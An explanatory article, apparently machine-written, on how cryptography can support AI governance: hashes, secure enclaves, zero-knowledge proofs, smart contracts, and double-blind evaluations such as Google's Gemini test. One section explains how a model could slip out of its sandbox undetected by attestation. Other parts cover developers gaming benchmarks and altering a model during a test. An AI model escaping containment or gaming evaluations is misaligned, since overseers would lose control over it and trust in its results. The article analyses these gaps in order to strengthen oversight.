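# Cryptography and AI governance: confidential computing, zero-knowledge proofs, blockchains and smart contracts

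## What these cryptographic tools do and why AI governance might want them

Cryptography is the study of methods for protecting and authenticating information. For most of its history it meant secret writing, but since the 1970s cryptographers have also found ways to prove who sent a file, to compute on data without being able to read it, and to keep shared records that no single party controls. AI governance is the work of governments, companies and outside researchers to make sure that people build and use artificial intelligence safely and follow the rules they have agreed on. Cryptography is relevant to much of this work because one party often needs to know something that another has good reason not to reveal.

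An auditor may want to test a new model for dangerous abilities, but the developer does not want to hand over the model weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model), because anyone with a copy can run it, sell it or train the safeguards out of it. The auditor does not want to hand over the test questions either, because a developer who has seen them can train the model to pass. A hospital may have scans that would improve a diagnostic model, but once it sends out a copy, it cannot control what happens to them. Two rival developers may each be willing to delay a risky training run if the other does the same, but neither trusts the other to do so.

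Cryptography could help in each case. The auditor could get proof of a fact about the model without getting access to the model itself. The hospital could let others use its data without giving them a copy. The rivals could back their promises with money controlled by a program that neither of them can stop. These tools still require trust, but in a chip maker, a group of institutions or a piece of mathematics rather than in the developer's word. Whether that is an improvement depends on the case.

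### Fingerprints, commitments and signatures

Suppose a developer finishes a model and publishes its hash before anybody tests it. A hash is a fixed-length fingerprint of a file, short enough to fit on one line even for a model of several hundred gigabytes. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. An outside tester then tests the file that has that hash. A year later, a regulator asks whether the model now serving customers is the one that passed. The developer lets an inspector hash the deployed file, and if the result matches the published hash, the deployed file is identical to the tested one.

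That is a real gain for almost no money, but it is easy to overrate. A hash identifies a file, whereas a chatbot's customers only send text to a data centre and get text back. A dishonest developer can keep the tested model on a disk for inspectors and serve customers a different one. Nor can a hash establish whether the tests were any good or whether anybody ran them. It also doesn't cover the filters and hidden instructions that surround a deployed model and change how it behaves. Adjusting a single weight to fix a fault changes the hash completely, just as swapping in a new model would. A company that updates its model every week must therefore either retest it every week or persuade the regulator that the change does not matter.

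A hash published before the test is also a commitment, which is a published value, often a hash, that fixes a secret file or number so that its owner cannot swap it later. Testers can also commit to their questions before seeing the model, and so prove afterwards that they did not pick them to suit the result. Outside AI, WikiLeaks has used Twitter to post hashes of documents it held, and in at least one case the documents it later released did not match the hashes, according to Garfinkel's *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies* (2021), a survey for non-specialists from the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford.

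If the secret is easy to guess, say a test score between 0 and 100, anyone can hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matches the published hash. To prevent this, the owner picks a long random number r, publishes the hash of r and the secret together, and reveals both at the end.

A single hash can also commit someone to a large collection. The owner hashes every item, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value is left, which forms a structure called a Merkle tree. To show that one item belongs to a collection of n, the owner reveals that item and about log₂ n hashes. For a million test questions that is 20 hashes, so a tester can commit to all of them with one published value and later reveal only the few in dispute.

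A digital signature is a mark that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone can check. The tester in the example can sign a statement that the model with this hash passed these tests on this date, so the developer can't forge a pass or alter the report undetected. The signed statement shows which model file was tested, but nothing described so far shows that the machine answering customers runs that file.

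### Checking what a distant machine runs

A secure enclave can supply that link. A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read through software. Most phones have one, which guards the face data used to unlock them. A developer can use an enclave to run its model on a rented machine without showing the cloud company the weights. Running programs in secure enclaves so that data stay encrypted in memory while in use is called confidential computing.

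Enclaves support remote attestation, in which the chip signs a statement identifying the software it has loaded, and a remote party can check that statement. If the statement covers the model's hash, a customer can compare that hash with the one in the tester's signed report. If the two match, the developer can show that the model answering questions is the one that passed the tests.

Running a model in an enclave slows it only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what AI and these tools can do for each other, puts the slowdown on NVIDIA's chips at under 7% for inference (running a trained model to get an output) on a language model with 8 billion weights, and near zero for one with 70 billion. But chip makers designed enclaves to keep out hostile software, and the server chips now in use give less protection than older designs against people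 with physical access to the machine, such as an AI company that owns its data centre.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and it doesn't need a trusted chip. A developer could use one to show that a given answer came from the model with the published hash while keeping the weights secret. Formally, there is a statement X, a piece of evidence w, and a checking procedure V(X, w). In an ordinary proof the prover hands over w so the other side can run V, but in a zero-knowledge proof the prover shows that they hold a w that passes the check without revealing it. For the developer, X is "the model with this hash gives this answer to this question", w is the weights, and V hashes the weights, runs the model on the question, and checks that the hash and answer match those in X.

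Garfinkel uses a simple game to show how someone can be convinced by evidence they never see. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two cups hold the same number of balls without telling him the number. She puts a secret number of balls in a bucket and announces what the total will be after she pours in one of the cups. Bob then chooses which cup. If the cups hold different numbers, her announcement can be right for at most one of them, so she gets caught half the time. They repeat the game with a new secret number each round. After 20 rounds, a cheating Alice has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, about one in a million, of going undetected, and Bob still does not know how many balls are in a cup.

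Cryptographers have shown that any mathematical statement that is practical to prove has a zero-knowledge proof. The most useful kinds are short, and anyone can check them quickly without interacting with the prover. Some of these still require trust in people, because their initial setup generates secrets, known as toxic waste, that let anyone who keeps a copy forge proofs.

### Computing on data that nobody shares

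Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Several hospitals could use it to train one diagnostic model on all their records while each keeps its own records private. A dating app does something similar by acting as a trusted intermediary, telling two people about a match only if both said yes and keeping refusals private. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that two people can get the same result without an intermediary, and later work extended this to any joint calculation and any number of parties. The first economically significant use came in 2008, when more than a thousand bidders in a Danish sugar beet auction kept their bids secret from one another and from the organisers. The usual weakness is that if enough of the computing parties collude, they can pool what they hold and reconstruct the inputs, though some protocols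 protect the data as long as one party stays honest.

Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on data that stay encrypted. A patient could send an encrypted question to a medical model and get back an encrypted answer, and the company running the model could read neither. In 2009, Craig Gentry found the first scheme that could handle any calculation. Homomorphic encryption protects the patient's data, but the patient would also need one of the tools for proving to confirm that the company ran the model it advertised.

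### Shared records and automatic promises

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep under rules that make past entries very hard to change. Each block of entries contains the hash of the block before it, so altering an old entry breaks every link after it. The computers agree on new blocks by a kind of vote. Ethereum, a widely used blockchain, accepts transactions that two-thirds of the participants have validated, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Cryptography and Computer Security* (2026). On open blockchains, which anyone can join, votes count in proportion to something scarce, such as computing power or deposited money, so that one person can't win by enrolling a million fake computers.

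AI developers could post the hash of every model on a blockchain before release, so that nobody could backdate a model or quietly delete one. This doesn't require a blockchain, because a single organisation can keep a log with the same chained hashes and publish the newest one, which makes any tampering visible. Estonia's government began using a service of this sort for some of its documents in 2008. Promoters and the press tend to call such services blockchains, which Garfinkel considers a mislabelling. A developer with only one model to record could simply publish its hash in a newspaper advertisement.

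A more distinctive feature of blockchains is the smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, holds assets and transfers them when its conditions are met. It is often compared to a vending machine, which releases the chocolate when a coin is inserted, without involving a court. Two rival AI developers could each deposit $100 million in a smart contract. If either developer trained a model above an agreed size, the contract would pay that developer's deposit to the other.

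The program can't observe data centres directly, so it depends on an oracle, a person, device or service that gives a smart contract information about the outside world. Here the oracle might be an inspector who reports the size of each training run. If a report is false, the program will still move money based on it.

The tools differ most in whom or what a user must trust, and in what that costs.

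| Tool | What a user must trust | Rough cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash, commitment, digital signature | Mathematics; the signer's care of the key | Next to nothing | Everywhere on the internet |
| Secure enclave with remote attestation | The chip maker, and whoever can touch the machine | Under 7% for a small language model | On sale; NVIDIA's version since 2024 |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Mathematics; for some kinds, the people who ran the setup | Heavy to make, light to check | In use in cryptocurrencies |
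| Secure multi-party computation | Mathematics; that the parties do not collude | About 1,000 times the work, for training a neural network (2021) | Live since 2008, for narrow tasks |
| Homomorphic encryption | Mathematics | Very roughly a billion times the work, for the fully general kind (2021) | Narrow uses |
| Blockchain and smart contract | A majority or two-thirds of the network; the program's authors | Every computer repeats the work, and users pay fees | In wide use, mostly in finance |
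| Oracle | Whoever makes the report | The price of an honest reporter | Varies with the reporter |

The two figures marked 2021 are Garfinkel's, and he allowed that further work might lower them. Relying on "mathematics" also involves trust. Cryptographers rely on most of these schemes because years of attacks have failed, which is good evidence but not a guarantee. Even so, in the middle rows, the less a user is willing to take on trust from a company, the more computing they need.

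### Structured transparency

Most real problems call for several tools at once. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), Trask, Bluemke and colleagues offered a way to work out which ones. They proposed that people design how information flows, specifying who should learn what, when, and what they may then do with it, instead of arguing over whether it should be private or open. They call an arrangement that meets such a design structured transparency.

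They begin with the copy problem. Whoever receives a copy of some information controls what happens to it next, and the sender has no technical means of recalling it. They think this problem has no solution, but that three other problems that make it worse are more tractable. The first is bundling. A barman who needs to know that a customer is old enough to drink reads a card that also shows her name, address and height. She cannot cut out the date of birth and show him only that, because the scrap would prove nothing. The second is editing, where the holder of information can alter it before passing it on and the recipient cannot tell. The obvious remedy for all of this is a trusted overseer who sees everything, but somebody then has to watch the overseer, which is the third problem, recursive oversight.

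The framework splits a flow of information into five parts. The comparison with posting a letter comes from the researchers themselves.

- Input privacy means that people can process information without being able to read it. For a letter, this is the envelope. Enclaves, secure multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption all provide it.
- Output privacy means that nobody can work backwards from a result to the data behind it. The letter-writer leaves the sensitive parts out. A statistician uses differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single person's record noticeably changes the answer.
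- Input verification means that the recipient can check where the information came from. A letter has a signature, and so does a file.
- Output verification means that the recipient can check that the agreed processing produced the result. The letter has an unbroken wax seal.
- Flow governance settles who may change the arrangement. The letter travels in a safe, and only some people know the combination.

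Not every case needs all five. Trask and colleagues discuss smart electricity meters, whose readings are detailed enough to reveal which television channel a household is watching. An energy company could extract the information it needs from the readings without holding a copy. Nobody in this example has a motive to falsify anything, so the two kinds of privacy and some outside control over the system would be enough. In an AI audit, the developer has a strong motive to present a model that behaves well for the audit, so verification takes the most resources.

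Bluemke, Collins and colleagues applied the framework to AI in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023). Their main use case is external scrutiny of the most capable models. Researchers would run agreed tests on a model they cannot copy, and the developer would prove which version they had tested and that the researchers' test code had run unaltered. Especially sensitive models could be tested only if several parties consented. At the time, Twitter, Microsoft and the governments of the United States, France and New Zealand were planning a similar project, which would let civil society researchers audit the companies' recommendation systems through PySyft, open-source software built for this purpose.

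The second case from Bluemke and colleagues is the running example of whether the deployed model is the one that was tested. They propose a public registry of models, audits and findings, with cryptographic evidence that a user's answers come from a registered model. They extend the idea to a market of competing private regulators, where the maker of an educational app could confirm that the exact model version it is buying is approved for use with children.

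The owner of a therapy chatbot could check that it follows its guidelines without reading anyone's sessions. Organisations that pool their data to build a model could share control over its use. They could also pool accident reports, with proof that each came from, say, a real employee of a real company, without naming the employee. The researchers had in mind the strange screenshots of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that had recently flooded Twitter. Some were doctored, and it was hard to tell which faults were real.

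The paper also argues for adopting open standards, modeled on the internet's, before practices become fixed. The software for outside testing, for official audits and for letting customers check an audit will overlap heavily, and there will be gaps if each piece is developed separately or if one company owns them all. This seems right, but the paper only describes possibilities and includes no experiments or costs.

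The framework also has a weakness that better software won't fix. Its proposed solution to recursive oversight is an auditor who learns only the results of targeted tests, which find only what somebody thought to look for. An auditor with full access to the files may also find problems nobody anticipated, which is a large part of an auditor's job. The design of an information flow also serves the interests of whoever designed it. Trask and colleagues warn that a firm could process people's data under perfect encryption and still use the results to manipulate them.

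### Garfinkel's seven predictions and six doubts

Garfinkel's survey collects seven predictions by researchers and engineers about what would follow if these tools spread. He chose them mainly for how much they would matter if they came true, and less for how likely they were. He wrote most of the survey in 2017, after a workshop on blockchains at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and revised it modestly for publication in 2021.

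Encrypted messages and untraceable digital money could leave police and intelligence services with far less information, but the same mathematics could also allow them to conduct narrower surveillance. Garfinkel compares this to a sniffer dog, which signals explosives in a bag and reveals nothing about the rest of the contents. Using secure multi-party computation, an agency would run software that looks for signs of crime in records held by phone and internet companies, and receive only a list of suspects. Garfinkel points out that this would help enforce unjust laws as effectively as just ones.

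A third prediction is that states could check one another's compliance with agreements without learning one another's secrets. Inspectors who watch a country dismantle a weapon may learn how the weapon works, and fear of that can prevent a treaty. Physicists showed in *Nature* in 2014 how a country could use a physical version of the game with the cups to prove that it is disposing of a genuine warhead without revealing the design. The fourth prediction is that timestamps could help people tell real photographs and documents from forgeries, which Garfinkel expected AI to make more necessary.

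The last three involve blockchains. Banks, technology companies and voting authorities could lose ground to programs that nobody owns. New kinds of organisation could appear whose money is controlled only by smart contracts and members' votes. Groups that cannot trust one another could also make binding deals. For example, states might pay large deposits into a smart contract and lose them if a quorum of other countries, or a set of sensors, reported a breach. Garfinkel thought this last use was unlikely but would be the most consequential of all if it happened.

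He weighed these against six obstacles, including the slowness of computing on encrypted data. The best-known blockchains handled a dozen or so transactions a second, while Visa handled tens of thousands. Governments could regulate the technology heavily if it threatened them. Open blockchains might also be less secure than they look. In 2021, four groups controlled more than half of the computing power behind Bitcoin, and researchers had described how a group with as little as a quarter of that power could grow to gain control.

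His two remaining objections are more interesting because faster computers would not resolve them. Smart contracts have to spell out every eventuality in advance, while ordinary contracts deliberately leave gaps for people to fill later through common sense, goodwill or a judge's ruling. An agreement between AI developers would have more gaps than most because AI changes so fast.

The other objection is that existing institutions may be good enough. For example, enthusiasts had suggested that smart contracts would let scattered citizens pledge money to a cause on condition that enough others did too. An ordinary company could run that service today, and people would have fair reason to trust it with the money. If the service barely exists, the reason is probably something other than a lack of cryptography. Garfinkel quotes a partial answer from Vitalik Buterin, who designed Ethereum. Buterin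 argues that large institutions earn trust slowly and expensively, and that the new tools might let small newcomers earn it cheaply.

Garfinkel concluded that it was too early to set limits on what the technology could do or to confidently forecast a transformation, partly because decades often pass between an invention and its wide use. He thought zero-knowledge proofs and computation on confidential data might make AI agreements easier to check, but he called the use of smart contracts to enforce them "probably not very likely". He also noted that it is much harder to prove that something does not exist than that it does, which limits what these tools could verify under an AI treaty. A developer might prove that a declared training run stayed under the agreed size, but that proof would not show that the developer has no undeclared run in another building.

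Garfinkel's caution has held up fairly well. In 2026 Allen and colleagues still considered efforts to combine AI with blockchains and related tools to be at a very early stage, and the Stanford Emerging Technology Review reported that warhead proofs had worked in experiments but had not been used in any treaty. The secure enclave, which is not among the thirteen technologies on Garfinkel's list, has come furthest for AI. It spread because it was cheap to run, which was possible because its users have to trust a chip maker.

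The Stanford review identifies another obstacle, which is that companies that make their money from customers' data have no reason to adopt privacy tools they would have to pay for and gain nothing from. The incentive is stronger for outside testing of AI models, because a developer who pays for the enclave also keeps its weights private.

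## Testing Gemini without showing the model or the questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for AI models. An outside evaluator normally tests a company's closed model by sending the questions through the company's API, the interface that lets outside software query the model. The company then receives every question in plain text. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a model that has already seen its test questions to a student who has peeked at the exam, whose perfect score means nothing. The alternative is for the company to give the evaluator the model's weights. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test designed to avoid disclosing either the questions or the weights.

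Contamination can be accidental. A company may log an evaluator's questions for ordinary reasons, and the logs may later end up in training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on the Google test, cites two studies of leaked benchmark questions. Xu and colleagues (2024) found strong evidence of leaks in roughly half of the 31 models they examined. Schaeffer and colleagues (2026) found that leaked questions inflate scores, especially in larger models. Companies have long promised evaluators not to keep their questions. They may well mean it, but an evaluator has no way to check that no copy survived.

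The problem arises only with closed models, since anyone can download an open one and test it on their own computers. Some evaluators get access to closed weights for work that requires it, such as reading a model's internal activity, but they tend to have close ties to the developer. As far as Trask and colleagues know, no developer has given an outsider an unprotected copy of a leading model just to keep a benchmark secret.

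Their paper mentions another abuse, in which a developer tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score. Singh and colleagues reported in 2025 that one leading developer had done this with 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Keeping the questions secret would not prevent this, because a developer could do the same with a benchmark it had never seen. An evaluator who has to approve every run would, at most, know how many runs there had been.

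### A rehearsal with nothing at stake

The nonprofit OpenMined develops PySyft, the software once planned for the audits of Twitter and Microsoft. In 2024 it tried the idea on AI models with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. Neither side risked exposing secrets, because the trial used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's confidential tests.

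*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how each organisation put its asset on its own server, along with a mock version that had the same format but invented contents. A researcher wrote the test code using only the mocks, and both organisations read, approved and signed it. The real files then travelled over encrypted connections to a secure enclave in Microsoft's cloud, built from an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100, the first graphics chip to support confidential computing. The enclave ran the code, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

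The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the model took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run, which is a long time for five rows of public data. They found the technical detail difficult and asked for something like the padlock in a web browser, which sums up many checks in one symbol. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which no company would accept for a commercial product.

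### How a distant party checks an enclave

Before sending secret questions to a machine in somebody else's data centre, an evaluator needs to know that its operators cannot read its memory and that it is running the agreed software. Remote attestation is supposed to establish both. In the scheme that Trask and colleagues set out for the 2026 test, it works as follows.

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate vouching for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
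2. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys this key when the enclave stops.
3. The software loads in layers, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. Each layer hashes the next before handing over control, so the resulting hashes, called measurements, cover the whole stack.
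4. The enclave generates a fresh pair of keys for encrypted messages.
5. The evaluator sends the enclave a random number. The chip signs a report that contains this number, the measurements and the public half of the message key. The random number shows that the report is new, because nobody could have put it into a report recorded last month.
6. The evaluator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares every measurement with the value it ought to have.
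7. If everything matches, the evaluator encrypts the questions with the key from the report and sends them. Only the enclave that produced the report can decrypt them, so an impostor gains nothing by passing on a genuine report from another machine.

The developer goes through the same checks separately before sending its weights, so neither side has to accept the other's verdict.

Step 6 depends on knowing what the measurements should be. A hash alone shows that the machine runs some fixed program, but not which one. A reproducible build solves this by turning public source code into a finished program that is the same, bit for bit, whoever builds it. Anyone can then build the software, hash it and publish the expected value. An evaluator without the time or skill to do this can rely on somebody else's build, and a single honest person who gets a different hash is enough to expose a substitution.

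The chip maker keeps the code for the lowest layers secret, so outsiders can't rebuild it. Users have to trust the chip maker for those layers, but they already do, since every report depends on its certificates. The chip maker also gives every customer the same code, so a cloud company can't prepare a special version for one victim, and a user can refuse to deal with a chip running an outdated version.

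None of this helps if the approved software is unsafe. For example, if the operating system allows remote logins, an administrator could wait for the chip to sign the report, then log in and change the program. Enclave software therefore has to run without a keyboard, screen or remote logins, and its programmers have to remove or restrict any function that sends messages out.

### Approving code that the other side wants to hide

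An enclave of this kind protects one customer from a cloud company. A double-blind test has two customers who also need protection from each other. The standard example is Andrew Yao's puzzle of two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing how much either has. They could use an enclave running a short program that takes two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Each millionaire reads the program, checks the signed report and types in the amount they have.

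That works because both can read the whole program. In a model test, parts of the code are themselves trade secrets. The developer's inference code reveals how the company builds its models, and the evaluator's scoring code may reveal the test's method. Yet if the developer submits code that the evaluator can't read, that code could copy the questions and send them to the developer.

Trask and colleagues get around this by restricting what hidden code can do. Any program is built from functions, which are built from smaller functions, down to basic operations such as adding two lists of numbers, which contain nobody's secrets. Most AI models use open-source libraries of such functions, and the functions that only calculate are easy to tell from those that use a network. So the developer submits its code with the sensitive parts blacked out, and a tool called syft-restrict confirms that the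 hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can hide parts of the scoring code in the same way, with a list chosen to keep the model's weights from leaking. PySyft shows each side the other's redacted code and runs nothing until both have approved. Whoever rents the enclave can also switch it off, but has no other extra power.

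This is an ingenious way to guard against leaks, but it protects less well against a misleading test. A list of permitted functions limits where the questions can go. Hidden code using only those functions could still make the model more cautious than the version customers use, because that takes only calculation.

### What happened in the test

The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small, cheap models. The participants call it "frontier class", which overstates its capability, but it was a commercial product whose weights Google keeps secret.

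Two organisations tested it. The first was AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of AI companies. It used questions taken from a reserve that no model had ever processed, part of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts are designed to elicit harmful material on subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private set of prompts, aimed at content that would be harmful in Singapore.

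The test ran on a single rented machine in Google's cloud, with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100. It used Confidential Space, a Google product that a medical project had already used for imaging models. Google streamed the weights into the enclave at startup. AVERI encrypted the prompts beforehand, then decrypted the answers and had its own staff judge them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

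The paper reports that the enclave reduces computing speed by less than 5%. This is NVIDIA's figure from 2023, which the 2024 pilot also quoted. The team did not measure the slowdown on Gemini, but the figure is close to Allen and colleagues' estimate for small language models, so there is little reason to doubt it.

The paper reports that two organisations with real secrets agreed to put them into the same enclave and that the test ran, which is the milestone the 2024 pilot had missed. It does not give Gemini's scores, the number of prompts or the time the test took, so an outsider learns nothing about whether the model is safe. The account also comes entirely from people who took part. Half of the paper's thirty authors list Google as an affiliation, and the first author, Andrew Trask, lists both Google and OpenMined.

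Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements, code review and coordinating the people involved have replaced hardware speed as the main bottleneck. The 28-minute call had already suggested this. They hope standard procedures will eventually reduce this work to something like the browser padlock that the 2024 participants asked for.

### Google on both sides of the check

The test fell short of the scheme in three ways, all of which the paper acknowledges.

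Google's code for running Gemini uses both proprietary and open-source functions. Rewriting the model to use only open-source layers would have taken too much engineering, so some of the code was neither inspected nor subject to the permitted list. Google told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement. But the list stopped hidden code from copying the questions, so for this part of the code the evaluators had to rely on the rest of the set-up and on Google's good faith.

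Outsiders also could not build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, because each build uses private signing keys that they do not have. Google does publish the source code and the expected measurements, and outside reviewers have validated the build process.

The third and most awkward shortfall is that a Google service signed and verified the attestation report. The company that made the model, owned the machine and supplied the operating system therefore also confirmed that everything was in order.

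The paper defends enclaves by arguing that a cloud company and a chip maker would have to collude to break one, and that they usually have little reason to. That argument is good when the cloud company has no stake in the test, but here the cloud company was Google, whose own model was being tested. The 2024 pilot had no secrets to protect, but its arrangement was better in this respect because Microsoft owned the machines, Microsoft and NVIDIA verified the reports, and neither had a model in the test.

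AVERI mainly gained protection against accidents, which a contract would not have provided. The prompts never passed in plain text through the systems where Google logs its customers' queries, so no engineer could add them to a training set by mistake. To read them deliberately, people at Google would have had to tamper with an enclave or falsify a report, which is a much bigger step than searching a database. If most contamination is careless, this setup prevents most of it. That protection is still much weaker than the "cryptographic guarantees" the paper advertises.

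Much of this could be fixed if the evaluator verified the reports independently, the parties rented a machine from a company with no stake in the result, and developers moved more of their code onto open libraries. The method also doesn't depend on Google. In June, Tinfoil (2026), which sells enclave services, described a very similar arrangement called a verifiable clean room.

Testing larger models this way is a harder problem. The Gemini test fitted on one graphics chip, while the largest models need many chips working together. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between those chips could leak information about the model, and said this would need study before anyone relied on larger clusters. Trask and colleagues name confidential clusters as their next step.

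### Would attestation catch a model that changed itself?

The 2026 paper also speculates that enclaves could make it safer to test very capable models on skills such as hacking. If a model tried to alter its weights, its harness (the software that gives it tasks and tools) or its sandbox (the restricted environment it runs in), the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would halt at once.

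The mechanism they describe would not do this. Each layer hashes the next as it loads, so a report requested an hour later contains the same measurements, whatever has happened in memory since. Because Google streamed the weights in during startup, the software measurements also don't cover them unless the measured software hashes the weights and adds the result to the report.

The most likely kind of escape, through a bug in the sandbox, would also leave no trace. The model would not need to change any measured file, because the bug was already in the sandbox that everybody inspected and approved.

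Attestation could catch a model that had altered the stored copy of its software, but only at the next restart, when the hashes would differ. Stopping a model while it is tampering would require a separate monitor that the model can't reach, and that continually checks the weights and code and can cut the power. Such a monitor may well be worth building, but the Gemini test did not include one.

### The owner of the machine

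The scheme has a deeper weakness that better software would not fix. In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can cheaply defeat the current enclaves of all three main chip makers, as Schneier reported in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

The chip makers reply that they did not design these enclaves to withstand physical attacks. Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, disagrees, because he thinks physical access is exactly the threat that enclaves are supposed to guard against. Who is right depends on the customer. The chip makers' answer is probably good enough for a bank that rents space in a large cloud, since the bank mostly worries about hackers and about other customers on the same machine. The cloud company would ruin its business by breaking into its customers' enclaves, and it has guards and locks to stop anyone else from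 trying.

An AI audit is different because the owner of the machine may be the party under scrutiny. A developer that hosts its own test controls the server, employs the technicians and guards, and has as much time as it likes. If it defeats the enclave, it can read the questions, and the signed reports are no longer evidence of anything. The attacks of 2025 show that it is no longer safe to assume that a cloud company could not recover the data by physically inspecting the memory. Trask and colleagues write that it could not, but the AMD and Google documents they cite date from 2020 and 2023.

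Changing where the test runs only shifts the risk. Hosting it with the evaluator exposes the developer's weights, and no developer is likely to agree to that. A neutral data centre is better if both sides trust its staff or can post someone to watch the machine.

How much this matters depends on what is at stake. Google seems unlikely to send a technician to break into its own server for a few hundred safety prompts, because being caught would hurt it far more than a good score would help. A company that could lose its licence to sell a model might be more willing to try. Rival states would be even more tempted, which is why a design such as the one in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* does not require chips that both sides trust.

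### Linking the score to the model that people use

The double-blind procedure also does not check that the weights Google loaded for the test are the ones it uses to serve the public, which matters to customers and regulators. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a system designed at the University of Cambridge that includes this check.

The auditor first agrees on the test code and questions with a regulator. The auditor and the developer each check the enclave's report, then upload their encrypted files. The enclave hashes the model, the code and the questions, runs the test and produces one overall score. It keeps both sides' code in a sandbox so that neither can tamper with the hashes or the result. The chip then signs a statement that binds the score to the hashes, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

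In the second half of the design, the company puts the model into service in another enclave, which fetches the signed statement from the log, hashes the weights as they load and aborts if the hash doesn't match. A user's software checks this enclave's report before it sends a prompt. Each answer comes back with its own signed statement, which links the model, its audit score, the prompt and the answer. If the answer turns out to be dangerous, the user can take this statement to a regulator as proof that a model with a passing score produced the answer. The researchers suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such a record in court after an accident to prove that the model driving the car had been audited.

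This is much closer to what a regulator needs than the Gemini test, but it exists only as a small prototype. The team ran Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, in Amazon's enclaves, which had no graphics chips. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. It produced fewer than two tokens (word fragments) a second, against 202 for the same model on an ordinary graphics chip. A hundred thousand tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without one, and 12 cents on the graphics chip. The enclave was therefore about 48 times as expensive as the graphics chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of the processor cores without the enclave. Most of the extra expense comes from the lack of graphics chips, since the enclave itself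 only roughly doubles the cost. The team expected a version with graphics chips to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times, which looks pessimistic compared with NVIDIA's figures.

The enclave's memory was also too small for the full model, so the team used a compressed copy that stores each weight less precisely. Their design lets an enclave compress the model and sign a statement that the small model came from the large one, so that a company can have the small one tested and deploy the large one. But the statement proves only where the small model came from. In the prototype, the compressed model got 51.4% of the knowledge questions right and the full one 58.9%, though the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in. The rates of toxic output were close, at 2.4% and 2.6%. A regulator would want that comparison for each model before accepting a test of one as a test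 of the other.

*Attestable Audits* relies on encrypted memory to defeat physical attackers, so the 2025 attacks undermine it too, at least on Intel and AMD chips, which the design is also meant to support. In the prototype, Amazon both supplied the enclave and owned the building it ran in. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from several makers, so that a user can believe the score if she trusts any one maker. But each extra enclave holds another copy of the weights and the questions, so an attacker who breaks any one of the chips can leak them.

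## Private AI services that prove which safety checks ran

The kind of enclave that hid test questions from Google can also hide customers' prompts, and companies have begun to sell it for that purpose. On 16 September 2026 Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models mainly to businesses, launched an encrypted version of Model Vault, its service for running models on machines reserved for one customer. A prompt is normally encrypted while it travels but sits in memory as plain text while the model processes it (Kerner 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). Cohere now runs the model in an enclave that spans an Intel or AMD processor and an NVIDIA graphics chip.

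The customer installs a small program, called a proxy, which runs the attestation check automatically and sends nothing if the check fails. Each answer comes with a certificate that the customer can keep as a record of the software that produced it. In the Gemini test, Google vouched for its own machine. But according to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the customer's proxy checks AMD processors directly and relies on NVIDIA for the graphics chip, while an Intel service checks the Intel machines.

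Cohere can still see which model a customer uses, when, and how much data passes. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* says the company could not be forced to hand over customers' prompts because it has no readable copy. That is true only if the software inside the enclave doesn't keep or forward one, and Cohere writes that software. Its documentation describes the code as open source, so that anyone can check. But at the launch, Kerner reported that Cohere still only planned to publish the full serving software. Until it does, customers can confirm that they are using the approved version but can't fully check what that version does with their prompts.

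Apple has run a service of this kind since 2024. Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for an iPhone, and Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* commits the company to hiding each request from everyone but the user, even Apple staff, and to keeping nothing after answering. In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company will publish every finished program that runs on these servers, and its devices will trust only software that Apple has approved. Outside researchers will get access to live machines set aside for study. For components that could leak data, attestation must rest on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so compromising one chip maker is not enough to defeat it. Apple planned to phase in these protections over the summer.

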